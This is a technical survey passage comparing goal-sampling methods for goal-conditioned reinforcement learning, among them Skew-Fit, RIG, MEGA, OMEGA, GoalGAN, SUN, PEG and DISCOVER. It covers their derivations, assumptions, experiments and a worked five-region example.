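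The direct proof in the appendix uses α for a different exponent than the main text does. In the appendix, the next distribution is proportional to p^α, with α between 0 and 1. In the main text, it is proportional to p^(1+α) when the densities are exact, so the appendix's α is the main text's α plus one. An α of 0 therefore means no skew in the main text, but in the appendix it makes the next distribution uniform in one step.

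### What the proof takes for granted

The analysis assumes that the outcomes are at least as varied as the goals. A policy that ignores its goals breaks this assumption, and a policy that tries to reach every goal can also break it if it is unskilled. Suppose the practice goals are spread evenly over the five regions, the success rates are those in the original example, and every failed attempt leaves the box in region 1. The box then ends up in regions 1 to 5 in 72, 17, 8, 2.4 and 0.4 percent of attempts, respectively. The entropy of these outcomes is 0.85 nats, which is lower than that of both the goals (1.61) and the past visits (1.06). More varied goals would not produce more varied visits until the policy had learned to reach more of them.

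Every state must also have some chance of occurring, a condition known as full support. Pong and colleagues suggest meeting this condition by having the agent occasionally act at random in an environment where it can get from any state to any other. This rules out environments where, for example, a box can fall off the table and the agent can't put it back.

A tiny chance of reaching a state is enough only because the analysis also assumes infinitely many samples. In the image experiments, the replay buffer holds 100,000 steps. A state that turns up once in a million steps would be missing from the buffer about 90 percent of the time, and no choice of α can give weight to a state the buffer does not contain. Skew-Fit can therefore make an agent practise opening a door only after something else has caused the door to move a few times.

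Continuity is a demanding condition here. The proof measures the distance between two distributions by the difference in their entropies, so a continuous map must send distributions with equal entropy to distributions with equal entropy. Skewing does not. If region 1 had 68.6 percent of the visits and the other four regions shared the rest equally, the entropy would also be 1.06 nats, but a skew of −0.5 would raise it to 1.48 instead of 1.41. The general limit result therefore does not strictly apply even to skewing with exact densities. Convergence is still proven in the idealised case, because the direct proof does not need continuity, but it is only plausible in the realistic case.

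The lemma also doesn't guarantee that a fixed α will keep working, because the range of safe values depends on p and q, which both change every round.

### Estimating density with an autoencoder

For images, Skew-Fit reuses RIG's variational autoencoder (VAE) as its generative model. To estimate the density of an image x, it draws ten latent codes z from the encoder's distribution for that image, written e(z | x) here, and averages

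p(z) p(x | z) / e(z | x)

The factor p(z) measures how typical the code is, and p(x | z) measures how well the decoder reproduces the image from it. Dividing by e(z | x) corrects for choosing codes that suit this image.

The decoder has a fixed variance, so ln p(x | z) equals a constant minus half the squared pixel error. Whether an image counts as rare therefore depends largely on how badly the VAE reproduces it. Poor reproduction often means that the training data contained few similar images, but it can also occur because the image is hard to compress, as television static is.

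The density estimates are unreliable early in training, when the VAE is inaccurate and changes quickly. A negative exponent also turns a density near zero into a very large weight. Pong and colleagues fix the variance of the encoder to keep the estimates from collapsing to zero. They also train the VAE without skew for the first 5,000 steps of the image tasks and the first 40,000 of the ant task, which made the algorithm more stable.

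### Skew-Fit in four rooms, a labyrinth and front of a door

The first experiment tests the sampler without the difficulty of learning to reach goals. A point starts in one of four connected rooms and always moves to the available position nearest its goal, with a small random error. With α = 0, the goals stayed mostly near the start. With α = −1, they spread almost evenly over all four rooms, and their entropy rose steadily across nine random seeds. The near-perfect policy satisfies the assumption about varied outcomes by design, so the result confirms the theory in a setting where its conditions roughly hold.

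In the second experiment, the ant had to learn to walk while choosing goals in a labyrinth. Random actions do not take it far from the start, and the walls make many positions impossible. Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit with HER, rank-based replay of rare experience, GoalGAN's generator, DISCERN's goal buffer and a bonus for visiting new states. All used soft actor-critic, with six seeds each. Only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The other goal samplers mostly set goals near the start, and the novelty bonus outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

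The image experiments used a simulated Sawyer arm that had to open a door, push a puck or pick up an object. The test goals were spread evenly over the valid states, and the score was the final distance from the goal, measured in position or door angle. Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit with RIG and several other methods, which they combined with RIG where necessary. Over six seeds per task, Skew-Fit ended closest to the goals. The other methods most commonly failed because their goal distribution collapsed. Without the skew, the imagined goals often showed the puck in its starting position.

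The sampler changed how often the arm picked up the object during training. With most methods, the pickup rate stayed nearly constant after the first 100,000 steps. With Skew-Fit, it rose significantly. After a few accidental pickups, Skew-Fit gave more weight to images of the object in the air, so it chose them as goals more often and the arm practised lifting.

Pong and colleagues also tried skew exponents of 0, −0.25, −0.5, −0.75 and −1 on the three image tasks. Performance was not very sensitive to the exact value. The best value differed between tasks, but −1 beat 0 on all three. On the pushing task, skewing roughly halved the final distance. Skew-Fit worked about equally well when they replaced soft actor-critic with another off-policy algorithm.

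On a physical Sawyer arm, one agent trained with RIG and another with RIG plus Skew-Fit, using a skew of −0.5. During training, nobody supplied goals or a task reward, or reset the door or arm between episodes. Every seven and a half minutes, each agent attempted five test goals. The Skew-Fit agent opened the door occasionally after three hours and nearly every time after five and a half. The RIG agent only started to open it after five hours. The difference is large, but it comes from a single run of each method.

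These comparisons are fairer than the early ones involving GoalGAN because the methods share a learning algorithm. The comparison with RIG still does not isolate the effect of the practice goals, because Skew-Fit also changes the training goals and the goal space. In the detailed algorithm, Skew-Fit trains the VAE on skewed data and draws the broadly chosen half of its relabeled goals from the skewed distribution, whereas RIG draws them from the prior.

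### An independent rerun

In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) separated some of these changes. They had RIG and a version of Skew-Fit draw practice goals from the same standard Gaussian prior, so the only difference was whether the VAE trained on ordinary or skewed data. The tasks were four mazes seen from above as images and a robot arm that had to escape from between four walls. They trained agents for 4 million steps, with six seeds per task, and measured average success over evenly spread goals.

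RIG's performance plateaued in every task. In the maze examined most closely, it never got past the first U-turn. The VAE had trained on so few images from beyond the turn that no latent code decoded to one, which left the agent unable to generate a goal there. Skewing the VAE's training data often removed this bottleneck. Part of Skew-Fit's advantage therefore comes from what the VAE learns to represent, even when the practice goals get no further weighting.

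Better goal selection did not make up for an unskewed VAE. Castanet and colleagues added four selection rules to RIG, two that favour rare goals and two that favour intermediate difficulty. The best combination averaged less than 60 percent success, while their method, DRAG, reached 80 percent without a selection rule.

Skew-Fit's results also varied widely between seeds. To explain why, Castanet and colleagues show that its weighting is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to cope with shifts in its data. In this case, an adversary reweights the images to make the VAE's loss as large as possible, while a penalty, scaled by λ, limits how far it departs from the original data. The adversary's best choice is to weight each image in proportion to exp(loss/λ). The loss is the negative logarithm of the image's density, so the weight is proportional to the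 density to the power −1/λ, which is Skew-Fit's weight with α = −1/λ.

This formula treats every image separately, so two nearly identical images can get very different weights if the VAE reproduces one of them badly. DRAG trains a second neural network to assign the weights, with a learning rate 500 times lower than the VAE's, so that similar images get similar weights and the weights change slowly. Its success was higher than Skew-Fit's and varied less between seeds.

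Castanet and colleagues also tried to make the density estimates more precise by averaging over ten latent codes per image instead of one, but neither method improved, and both did slightly worse on average. This supports their view that Skew-Fit's instability comes from abrupt differences between weights rather than from sampling noise. They tested seven exponents for Skew-Fit, from −100 to −0.1, and chose −1 as the best, so a poorly tuned skew is unlikely to explain the gap between the two methods.

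With the VAE trained on DRAG's weighted data, sampling rare goals more often did not improve performance further. Smoothly favouring goals of intermediate difficulty did help, but a hard cut-off on difficulty like GoalGAN's made performance worse. When the representation already covers rare states, it may therefore be better to choose goals that improve control.

### Rare goals the agent cannot reach

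A global density is the same wherever an episode begins. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) criticises Skew-Fit and similar samplers for committing to rare goals that the agent may be unable to reach. It gives the example of two sealed rooms of equal size, with the agent starting more often in one than in the other. At α = −1, Skew-Fit would place half its goals in each room, so the goal would be unreachable in half of all episodes, whichever room the agent started in.

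SUN instead picks the goal with the highest value of V(s, g) / n(g). Here n(g) counts visits to the goal and its surroundings, and V(s, g) estimates how reliably and quickly the agent can reach the goal from its current state s. An unreachable goal has a V of zero, so its score is zero however rare it is. If we use the success rate as V and ignore speed, the scores in the five-region example are proportional to 1.6, 3.4, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0. SUN would choose region 3, while Skew-Fit at α = −1 would treat all five regions alike. Yang and colleagues report better exploration than earlier methods in environments with unreachable states and one-way moves.

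An algorithm can favour the edge of the explored area without estimating density. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that picks random points in the task space and starts exploring from the stored state nearest to each. If the stored positions on a one-metre table are 10, 11, 12 and 40 cm, the one at 40 cm is nearest to 74 percent of the table, so it is chosen 74 percent of the time. With this method, a simulated four-legged robot learned to climb a 40 cm box in about 65 percent fewer iterations than with the best competing method that used no demonstrations. Those competitors did not include Skew-Fit. Unlike Skew-Fit, the method needs a known, bounded task space and a simulator that can restart from any state.

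Other recent work keeps the density weighting. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) train a four-legged robot to produce many behaviours without a task reward. They choose what to practise with probability proportional to (q + ε)^(−β), where β sets the strength of the preference for rare behaviour and the small constant ε keeps the weights finite. In simulation, this led to better performance on later tasks than other exploration strategies did, and the policies worked on a real robot without further training. They also had to add a second objective that favours natural movement, because the robot dragged its feet when trained for coverage alone.

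*GoalKDE*, the sampler in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), goes further and always chooses the stored state with the lowest estimated density as the goal. Skew-Fit's weighting approaches the same rule as α falls towards minus infinity.

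## Practising the least-visited goals the agent can still reach

Skew-Fit aims to divide practice equally among the places the agent knows. Maximum entropy goal achievement (MEGA) instead devotes nearly all practice to the places the agent has reached least often. Pitis and colleagues designed MEGA for tasks whose test goals are so far from the start that HER fails.

### Test goals beyond the agent's range

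Pitis and colleagues demonstrate the failure with a simulated arm that has to lift a box. HER practises on the test goals themselves. In the usual version of the task, half of these goals lie on the table and the rest are up to 45 cm above it, a mixture the task's designers chose so that HER could solve it. As the goals moved higher, the HER agent could no longer solve the task in a reasonable time.

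Relabeling cannot close the gap, because the agent learns only about heights the box has already reached. The chance that random actions will reach a goal falls exponentially with the number of steps required, a difficulty known as the long-horizon problem. Pitis and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore distant goals at first and set itself nearer ones that extend its range.

### From matching the test goals to spreading out

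Their derivation starts with the replay buffer. An off-policy learner can attach any goal to any stored step, so the goals the agent was pursuing at the time do not matter in themselves. Only the contents of the buffer do. Every successful route to a goal passes through that goal, so Pitis and colleagues assume that the buffer becomes more useful for a goal each time the agent achieves it. If p_test is the distribution of test goals and p_ach the distribution of all goals achieved so far, the practice goals should then make

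KL(p_test ‖ p_ach)

as small as possible. This is the divergence that is infinite as long as the buffer contains none of the test goals. To make it finite, the agent has to spread into new territory, and it usually has no reliable clue about the direction. Straight-line distance to the test goals can lead into a dead end. Pitis and colleagues conclude that the agent should expand in every direction, like a breadth-first search, and they express this as maximising H[p_ach], the entropy of everything achieved so far. They relate this objective to empowerment, but what it measures directly is where the agent has been.

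### How much entropy one visit adds

Suppose the buffer holds N achieved goals and the next attempt adds one more, in a place whose share of the buffer is p. With η = 1/N, Pitis and colleagues define the entropy gain as

ΔH = p ln p − (p + η) ln(p + η)

and prove that the practice goal with the highest expected gain also gives the highest expected entropy after the attempt. As the buffer grows, ΔH/η approaches −1 − ln p, so the gain depends only on how rare the place is.

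The formula leaves out the rescaling that keeps the shares adding up to one, which affects all places equally. With the rescaling, the entropy changes by about (−ln p − H)/N. In the five-region example, H is 1.06 nats, so a visit raises the entropy if the region's share is below e^−1.06, or about 35 percent. Only region 1 is above that share, so another visit there lowers the entropy. With 10,000 past visits, one more to region 5 adds about 0.00035 nats, roughly ten times as much as one more to region 2.

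An agent chooses what to pursue, however, and may end up somewhere else. Let q(g′ | g) be the probability that it achieves g′ when it pursues g. In the limit of a large buffer, the best practice goal g maximises

KL( q(· | g) ‖ p_ach ) + H[ q(· | g) ]

The divergence is larger when outcomes differ from the agent's history, and the entropy is larger when they differ from one another. Their sum is the average of −ln p_ach(g′) over the outcomes. If the agent always achieves the goal g it pursues, g is the only outcome and the sum reduces to −ln p_ach(g), so the best goal is the one with the lowest density.

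That condition matters a lot. We can use the success rates from the original example to calculate the average of −ln p for each region under three assumptions about failed attempts.

| Region pursued | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never fails | 0.51 | 1.39 | 2.30 | 3.22 | 4.61 |
| Failures end one region short | 0.51 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.41 | 3.25 |
| Failures end in region 1 | 0.51 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

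Values above 1.06 raise the entropy of the history. If failed attempts end one region short of the goal, region 5 is the best goal even though the agent reaches it only 2 percent of the time, because the failures add visits to region 4. If failed attempts end back in region 1, pursuing region 4 or 5 lowers the entropy on average, and the agent would do better to practise in region 2 or 3.

Pitis and colleagues tried learning q from data in a maze. The learned q took slightly fewer steps to reach 95 percent success than choosing the goal with the lowest density, but training took three times as long. It also produced less entropy early on, when the model had little data. This difficulty is partly unavoidable, because a goal is no longer rare by the time the agent has pursued it often enough to predict the outcome. They therefore kept the lowest-density rule and added safeguards to make its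 assumption roughly true.

### The MEGA algorithm

At the start of each episode, MEGA chooses a goal as follows:

1. It draws 100 candidates at random from the goals achieved so far.
2. It discards candidates that the value function rates as out of reach.
3. It picks the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated density.
4. The agent pursues this goal, and each time it achieves the goal during the episode, the share of random actions rises by ten percentage points.

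The agent estimates density with a kernel density estimator, which places a small bump of probability on each of 10,000 past goals and adds the bumps up. In a maze test, a neural density model worked equally well. A substitute that needs less computation, which treats a goal as rare if a network predicts poorly there, made very slow progress.

The cutoff in step 2 adapts to the agent's recent success rate. It starts at −3, or roughly three steps from the goal. If the agent has achieved more than 70 percent of its practice goals over the last ten episodes, the cutoff drops by one, which admits goals about one step farther away. If the agent has achieved fewer than 30 percent, the cutoff rises by one.

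Step 4 takes the agent beyond the places it already knows. In plots from the ant maze, the ant walks almost directly to its goal and then wanders around it, leaving a flower-shaped pattern of tracks. Without this step, the agent learned considerably more slowly in one maze and sometimes failed to find any solution in a block-stacking task. The cutoff slightly slowed learning in the maze but sometimes kept the stacking agent's performance from collapsing.

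### Uneven practice for an even history

Suppose MEGA's density estimates rank the five regions correctly. Without the cutoff, the practice goal comes from region 5 whenever at least one of the 100 candidates lies there, and the probability of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. If the cutoff removes region 5, the goal comes from region 4 whenever at least one candidate lies there.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 | Entropy (nats) |
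|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 1.06 |
| Practice goals without the cutoff | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 36% | 63% | 0.69 |
| Practice goals if the cutoff removes region 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0% | 0.09 |

In both cases the practice goals are less evenly spread than the past visits. This is because MEGA is designed to even out the whole history of visits, and the quickest way to do that is to practise where visits are fewest. Suppose the buffer holds 10,000 visits, and every attempt succeeds and adds one visit. If the agent always pursues the least-visited region, it will have visited each region 6,000 times after another 20,000 attempts. If it spread those attempts evenly instead, region 1 would still hold 33 percent of the visits and region 5 only 14 percent.

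Pitis and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 101 positions in a row, starting in the middle. An agent that aimed for a position reached it 40 percent of the time and otherwise landed one or two positions to either side. Always choosing the least-visited position evened out visits across positions almost as fast as an oracle given the outcome probabilities, and much faster than sampling evenly from the known positions. It found new positions more slowly than the oracle because it used some attempts on rarely visited positions in the interior.

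A real agent also has to travel to its goal, and the states it passes through enter the buffer. Yang and colleagues found an extreme case in a pendulum that builds up momentum by swinging. Their agent had to pass through the same slow, low positions many times to reach each rare one, and the entropy of its visits fell even as it sought out rare states.

### Turning towards the test goals

An agent that spreads out forever wastes effort if a user has already specified the test goals. Pitis and colleagues therefore propose a second version, OMEGA, which practises a test goal with probability α and otherwise chooses a goal as MEGA does. The probability is

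α = 1 / max( b + KL(p_test ‖ p_ach), 1 )

While the buffer contains no test goals, the divergence is infinite and α is zero. With b = −3, the value used in the experiments, α rises from 0.1 at a divergence of 13 nats to 0.5 at 5 nats and 1 at 4 nats. With b = 1, α would stay below 1 until the two distributions matched exactly, which may never happen because the history always has a surplus of states near the start.

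Under OMEGA, the five-region agent would count as ready for the test goals. Its divergence from evenly spread test goals is 0.80 nats, so α is 1, and region 5 would be the goal in one episode out of five. The formula measures only whether the buffer contains the test goals, not how reliably the agent reaches them, so the agent would count as ready even though it reaches region 5 on only 2 percent of attempts.

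### Results with a shared learner

Pitis and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks that HER cannot solve.

| Task | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Point maze | Move a point from one corner of a maze to the opposite corner in 50 steps, without seeing the walls |
| Ant maze | Walk the ant around a U-shaped corridor within 500 steps |
| Lifting | Grasp a box and hold it at a target 20 to 45 cm above the table |
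| Stacking | Move two blocks to a new position and leave one on top of the other |

The five baselines were HER; a sampler that draws from past achieved goals, as RIG does; a "diverse" sampler that works like Skew-Fit at α = −1; a GoalGAN-style sampler that picks the candidate whose predicted success is closest to 50 percent; and a sampler that always picks the goal with the lowest value, meaning the most distant one. Each method had three seeds according to the main results, but five according to the appendix. All the methods used the same off-policy learner with relabeling and the same extra exploration after reaching a goal, and all except HER drew their candidates from past achieved goals. The GoalGAN-style sampler did not use the value cutoff because it predicts success itself.

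MEGA and OMEGA learned fastest overall. In the point maze they reached the target corner after about 2,000 episodes, or 100,000 steps, while no baseline had meaningful success within a million steps. The entropy of their achieved goals also rose much faster than the baselines', and they began to reach the test goals at about the time this entropy levelled off. The diverse sampler chose goals fairly evenly but explored slowly, since most of the places the agent had already reached were in the interior of the explored area.

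The GoalGAN-style sampler also succeeded in the ant maze, in about as many steps as MEGA. It tends to push deep in one direction and ignore nearer goals that might lead to other paths. This does little harm in the ant maze, a corridor with two turns and no dead ends, but it made the sampler fail in the point maze, which has branches and dead ends. Pitis and colleagues suspect that MEGA's wider spread of achieved goals would make its ant more robust to a change in the test goals, but they did not test this.

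With the sampler that repeated past achievements, the agent reached nearly all its practice goals, even in the stacking task, because those goals were rarely new. A high success rate in training can therefore be a sign that the sampler rarely picks new goals.

This is the cleanest comparison of practice goals so far because every method shares one learner, but Pitis and colleagues tuned that learner for MEGA, in the point maze, and then used the same settings for every method. They tried 32 relabeling mixtures and 96 combinations of other settings for the learner, and nine combinations of the GoalGAN-style sampler's own two settings. The baselines, which failed completely in the point maze, might do better there with settings chosen for them, although tuning alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

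### Speed-ups that come from the learner

The largest reported improvements compare MEGA with published results for other agents. In the point maze, the best earlier method needed about 7.5 million steps to reach 90 percent success, almost 100 times as many as MEGA. In the ant maze, the comparison agent needed about 25 million steps, around ten times as many as MEGA. Both earlier agents used an on-policy learner, so these ratios reflect differences in the learner as well as the goal sampler.

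The comparison with the original GoalGAN is even less informative about sampling. GoalGAN covered 71 percent of a smaller ant maze in about 175 million steps. Pitis and colleagues found that in a maze of that size, both MEGA and plain HER, which has no curriculum, learned more than 1,000 times as fast. They attribute the improvement to off-policy learning and relabeling, and note that a maze this small hardly poses a long-horizon problem.

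### Goals off the edge of the table

MEGA learned to stack two blocks without demonstrations or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks, but its performance began to deteriorate after about 5 million steps. The simulated table has no rim, and the arm often knocked a block onto the floor. Each landing place went into the buffer as a rare achieved goal, so the sampler began choosing goals off the table.

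Neither safeguard prevented this. Drawing candidates from the buffer only ensures that the agent has achieved a goal once, perhaps by accident. The cutoff depends on the value function, which was trained on few examples from the floor and may overrate goals there. Goals on the floor probably also stay rare however often the agent pursues them, because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. OMEGA remained stable because its agent had switched to the test goals, which were all on the table.

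Pitis and colleagues warn that an unconstrained agent that sets its own goals may begin to set unsafe ones. The entropy objective treats a block on the floor the same as a block on top of another, because blocks have seldom been in either place. A simulator puts the blocks back at the start of the next episode, but a physical robot with the same objective could spend hours throwing things off a table, and someone would have to pick them up.

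### Better tests of what is reachable

MEGA's density model counts every arrival at a place, whether or not the agent was trying to get there. A place can therefore look familiar although the agent cannot reach it on command. Castanet and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared MEGA with their own sampler, which predicts success and favours intermediate difficulty. MEGA discovered all the valid goals in their tasks, but its average success then levelled off in almost all of them. Once every reachable place had been visited, nothing directed practice to the places that the agent had reached but not mastered. (In the ant maze and the lifting task, the two methods did about equally well.)

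When walls were added partway through training, MEGA's success stayed below the peak it reached when it trained with those walls from the start. MEGA picks goals that are rare in its buffer, and the buffer still held old visits to the newly blocked places, so MEGA did not treat them as rare. The study's own sampler returned to the affected goals and recovered. Each method had only four seeds, but the explanation for MEGA's result follows directly from how it picks goals.

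Yang and colleagues' method, SUN, replaces MEGA's cutoff with a continuous trade-off between reachability and rarity. In the five-region example, SUN would choose region 3, while MEGA would choose region 4. In two grid worlds with sealed-off or one-way areas, adding the reachability factor made the agent choose unreachable goals about an eighth as often as it did with rarity alone. SUN also picks a new goal during an episode if the current goal's estimated value falls below what it was when the agent chose it, as can happen when the agent slips through a one-way door. MEGA keeps its goal until the episode ends.

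Yang and colleagues tested SUN with 20 seeds per task against two methods that measure novelty by how much several value functions disagree. Averaged over training and over most of their tasks, SUN covered 86 percent of the goal space, compared with 79 and 74 percent for the other two and 40 percent for random exploration. They did not run MEGA, reasoning that both competitors had already outperformed it. They also list MEGA among methods that score goals by novelty alone, overlooking its cutoff. Like MEGA, SUN can choose only goals already in the buffer, and its visit counts become useless for images because nearly every observation is unique.

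A stricter test of reachability is not always better. If reachability is the only criterion, the best goal is wherever the agent already stands. Some agents can also learn from failed attempts. The agent of Matthews and colleagues, which updates its estimates for all goals after every step, still learned a lot from episodes with an impossible goal in a version of the survival game Craftax. When they trained it on smaller sets of goals, it got worse at making a stone pickaxe, probably because those sets lacked the easier goals that lead up to it. A reachability filter that removes too many goals could have the same effect.

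An agent can also use its failures to learn which goals are within reach. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) describes an agent with an upper level that chooses subgoals and a lower level that carries them out. The agent's buffer stores both successes and the points where failed attempts stopped, so the upper level learns which subgoals the lower level cannot reliably reach. A separate exploration policy still targets rarely visited areas.

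### Returning first, then exploring

*Go-Explore* (2019) introduced the idea of travelling to a rarely visited place and exploring from there. Its algorithm keeps an archive of distinct situations and how to reach them. It chooses a situation, returns to it without random actions on the way, and only then starts to act at random.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue for separating the two stages. They say earlier exploration methods failed because agents forgot how to get back to promising places, and because random actions threw them off course before they arrived. The second problem gets worse with distance. If one action in ten is random and half of those random actions ruin the route, an agent completes a 50-step trip only about 8 percent of the time.

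The main version of the method returns to an earlier state by restoring a saved state of the simulator. Its final policies beat the average human score on all eleven Atari games tested that had been hard for earlier methods. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are far apart, the mean score was 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method.

Restoring a saved state gives the agent coverage but no control. The exploration stage produces sequences of actions that worked once, and a second stage has to train a policy on them before the agent can cope with random disturbances. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a goal-conditioned policy to return to archived situations. The policy learns to follow the best known route through the archive. After arriving, the agent either acted at random or used the policy to pursue further goals, which a simple rule picked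 from neighbouring or archived situations. Pursuing further goals eventually uncovered more than four times as many new situations as acting at random. MEGA resembles this version but uses a density estimate in place of the archive's separate cells. Ecoffet and colleagues list that change among the variants still to be tried.

*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) borrows the idea of a frontier from classical search algorithms, which keep one list of states still to expand and another of states already expanded. Its subgoals are state-action pairs, so a familiar state can in principle stay on the frontier because the agent has seldom tried a particular action there.

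### Planning where an attempt will lead

A rare place can be a poor place to explore from. It may be a dead end, or the agent may fail on the way and finish somewhere familiar. To avoid both problems, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, choose the goal g that maximises

E[ V_explore(s_T) ]

where s_T is the state in which the current policy ends up when it pursues g, and V_explore estimates how much the agent would learn by exploring from there. Their method, PEG, predicts s_T by simulating each attempt in a learned model of the environment. This brings back the outcome distribution q that MEGA removes by assuming success. It also makes a reachability filter unnecessary, since the goal itself need not be reachable. PEG sometimes commanded the ant to stand inside a wall, because trying to get there took it somewhere useful.

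Hu and colleagues compared PEG with MEGA and Skew-Fit using the same learner, the same exploration policy after each attempt, and ten seeds per method. PEG did best on all four tasks. Halfway through training in an ant maze with an extra turn, PEG had recorded about 68,000 states in the farthest part of the maze, compared with about 3,000 for MEGA. In a three-block stacking task, PEG succeeded about 30 percent of the time, while every other method's success rate was close to zero. The table in that task had walls around it, so the experiment does not show whether PEG would avoid the off-table goals that caused problems for MEGA.

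The ant results probably overstate PEG's advantage over MEGA as Pitis and colleagues designed it. Hu and colleagues used the ant's full 29-dimensional state as the goal, whereas the original used two coordinates. Kernel density estimates get much less reliable as dimensions are added, and an unusual arrangement of legs can make a familiar position look rare. Hu and colleagues did check that their versions of MEGA and Skew-Fit outperformed the originals, but the comparison is still better evidence about large goal spaces than about small, well-chosen ones. Errors in PEG's learned model could also mislead it on long tasks.

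### Exploring towards a single target

Spreading out in every direction becomes expensive as the goal space grows. If we divide each dimension into ten parts, two dimensions give 100 cells and six give a million. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, consider an agent with a single distant target g\*. From the goals achieved so far, it picks the one that maximises

α [ V(s₀, g) + β σ(s₀, g) ] + (1 − α) [ V(g, g\*) + β σ(g, g\*) ]

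Here V is the average prediction of several value functions, σ measures their disagreement, and s₀ is the starting state. The part weighted by α favours goals that the agent can reach but has not mastered. The rest favours goals that seem close to the target, or whose distance from it is still uncertain. The agent learns to estimate this distance from its own experience, so the estimate can account for walls, which straight-line distance ignores. The method adjusts α to keep the success rate in practice near a chosen level. A rate of about 50 percent worked best, which is in the middle of the range that MEGA's cutoff is meant to produce.

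In randomly generated mazes, MEGA and the other samplers without a target eventually succeeded in two dimensions but consistently failed above three, while DISCOVER solved mazes with up to six dimensions. DISCOVER also learned faster than MEGA in the ant maze and in a task where an arm moves a cube, across ten seeds per method.

These results don't establish Yang and colleagues' suggestion that SUN would beat MEGA. Yang and colleagues tested DISCOVER without the part of its formula that refers to the target, and that part accounts for much of DISCOVER's advantage.

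The cube task has no boundaries, like the stacking task in which MEGA sent blocks off the table. Some of the samplers without a target did worse on the cube task than HER, which commanded the target in every episode. Diaz-Bone and colleagues attribute this to time spent exploring parts of the space unrelated to the target.

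## Comparing how strongly each sampler favours rare states

RIG, Skew-Fit and MEGA all choose practice goals based on the states the agent has visited. They differ in how strongly they favour the rare ones, and a single number can express most of that difference.

Let p be a region's share of past visits. An agent that picks a past state at random practises in that region with probability p. With exact density estimates, Skew-Fit multiplies p by a weight of p^α, so the region's share of practice is proportional to

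p × p^α = p^(1+α)

Pong and colleagues use the exponent α only for Skew-Fit. The α values for the other samplers follow from their definitions and are not published results. RIG has an α of about 0 because its prior approximates the distribution of states the agent has visited.

Region 1 in the five-region example has 60 times as many past visits as region 5. At α = 0, the sampler also picks it as the practice goal 60 times as often as region 5. At α = −0.5, the ratio shrinks to the square root of 60, or about 8, and at α = −1 the sampler picks the two regions equally often. At α = −2, it picks region 5 60 times as often as region 1. As α falls further, nearly all practice goals come from the rarest region.

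MEGA approximates this limit by drawing 100 candidates from past achieved goals and taking the rarest, so it can miss a rare region if none of the candidates come from it. No single α reproduces MEGA's preference for rare states. In the example, without MEGA's cutoff, the ratio of practice between regions 5 and 4 matches an α of about −1.4, while the ratio between regions 4 and 3 matches an α of about −5.5. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, region 5 would be the goal in practically every episode.

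HER and GoalGAN cannot be placed on the scale. HER takes its practice goals from outside, so doubling the visits to region 5 would not change them. GoalGAN depends on success rates and drops both the most and the least visited regions. No α does that, because p^(1+α) either rises or falls steadily with p. GoalGAN may still favour rare states for a while, since agents tend to be less reliable in places they have seldom visited.

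The table shows each rule applied to the same agent. The last column gives the share of practice episodes in which the agent would reach its goal.

| Sampler | What it optimises | α | Practice in regions 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 (%) | Entropy (nats) | Success in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER, with evenly spread requests | No goal-choice objective of its own | none | 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 1.61 | 47% |
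| RIG | Fit of its model to past observations | 0 | 60 / 25 / 10 / 4 / 1 | 1.06 | 85% |
| GoalGAN, new goals only | Average success, through goals of intermediate difficulty | none | 0 / 33 / 33 / 33 / 0 | 1.10 | 46% |
| Skew-Fit, mild | Entropy of the practice goals | −0.5 | 41 / 26 / 17 / 11 / 5 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Skew-Fit, full | Entropy of the practice goals | −1 | 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 1.61 | 47% |
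| MEGA, no cutoff | Entropy of all achieved goals | towards −∞ | 0 / 0 / 0.6 / 36 / 63 | 0.69 | 6% |
| MEGA, cutoff settled | Entropy of all achieved goals | towards −∞ | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 40% |

HER and full Skew-Fit have identical rows here, but they would differ if the box reached a sixth region, because Skew-Fit would start practising there, whereas HER would do so only if it were given a goal in that region.

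The figures suggest a rough guide to choosing among the samplers, when read with the results in earlier sections:

- If the agent already reaches the test goals now and then, it can practise on them directly, as with HER.
- If the goals are images and nobody can list the valid ones, Skew-Fit with α near −1 is a reasonable start.
- If the test goals lie far beyond the agent's range and a few well-chosen coordinates describe them, MEGA expands fastest. OMEGA suits the same case when the test goals are known. Both need an environment in which rare places are worth visiting.
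- If the agent has been almost everywhere but reaches many places unreliably, a sampler based on intermediate difficulty is better, provided that luck does not decide the outcomes.

RIG's unweighted prior makes sense mainly when the collected data already cover what users will ask for.

### Strength and direction

The two MEGA rows have the same preference for rarity but completely different practice goals. MEGA's cutoff tightens whenever the agent reaches fewer than 30 percent of its recent goals. If the value function ranks the five regions correctly, the cutoff eventually removes region 5, where the success rate is 2 percent, and region 4, where it is 12 percent. Region 3, at 40 percent, falls within the range where the cutoff does not change, and the agent practises there until it improves.

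Samplers differ in both strength and direction. Strength, measured by α, is how much extra practice a rare goal gets. Direction is which goals can get that practice, and it depends on factors including the coordinates that define rarity, the filters that remove goals, and the source of the candidates. Two agents with α = −1 can spread out differently if one measures the table in metres and the other in pixels.

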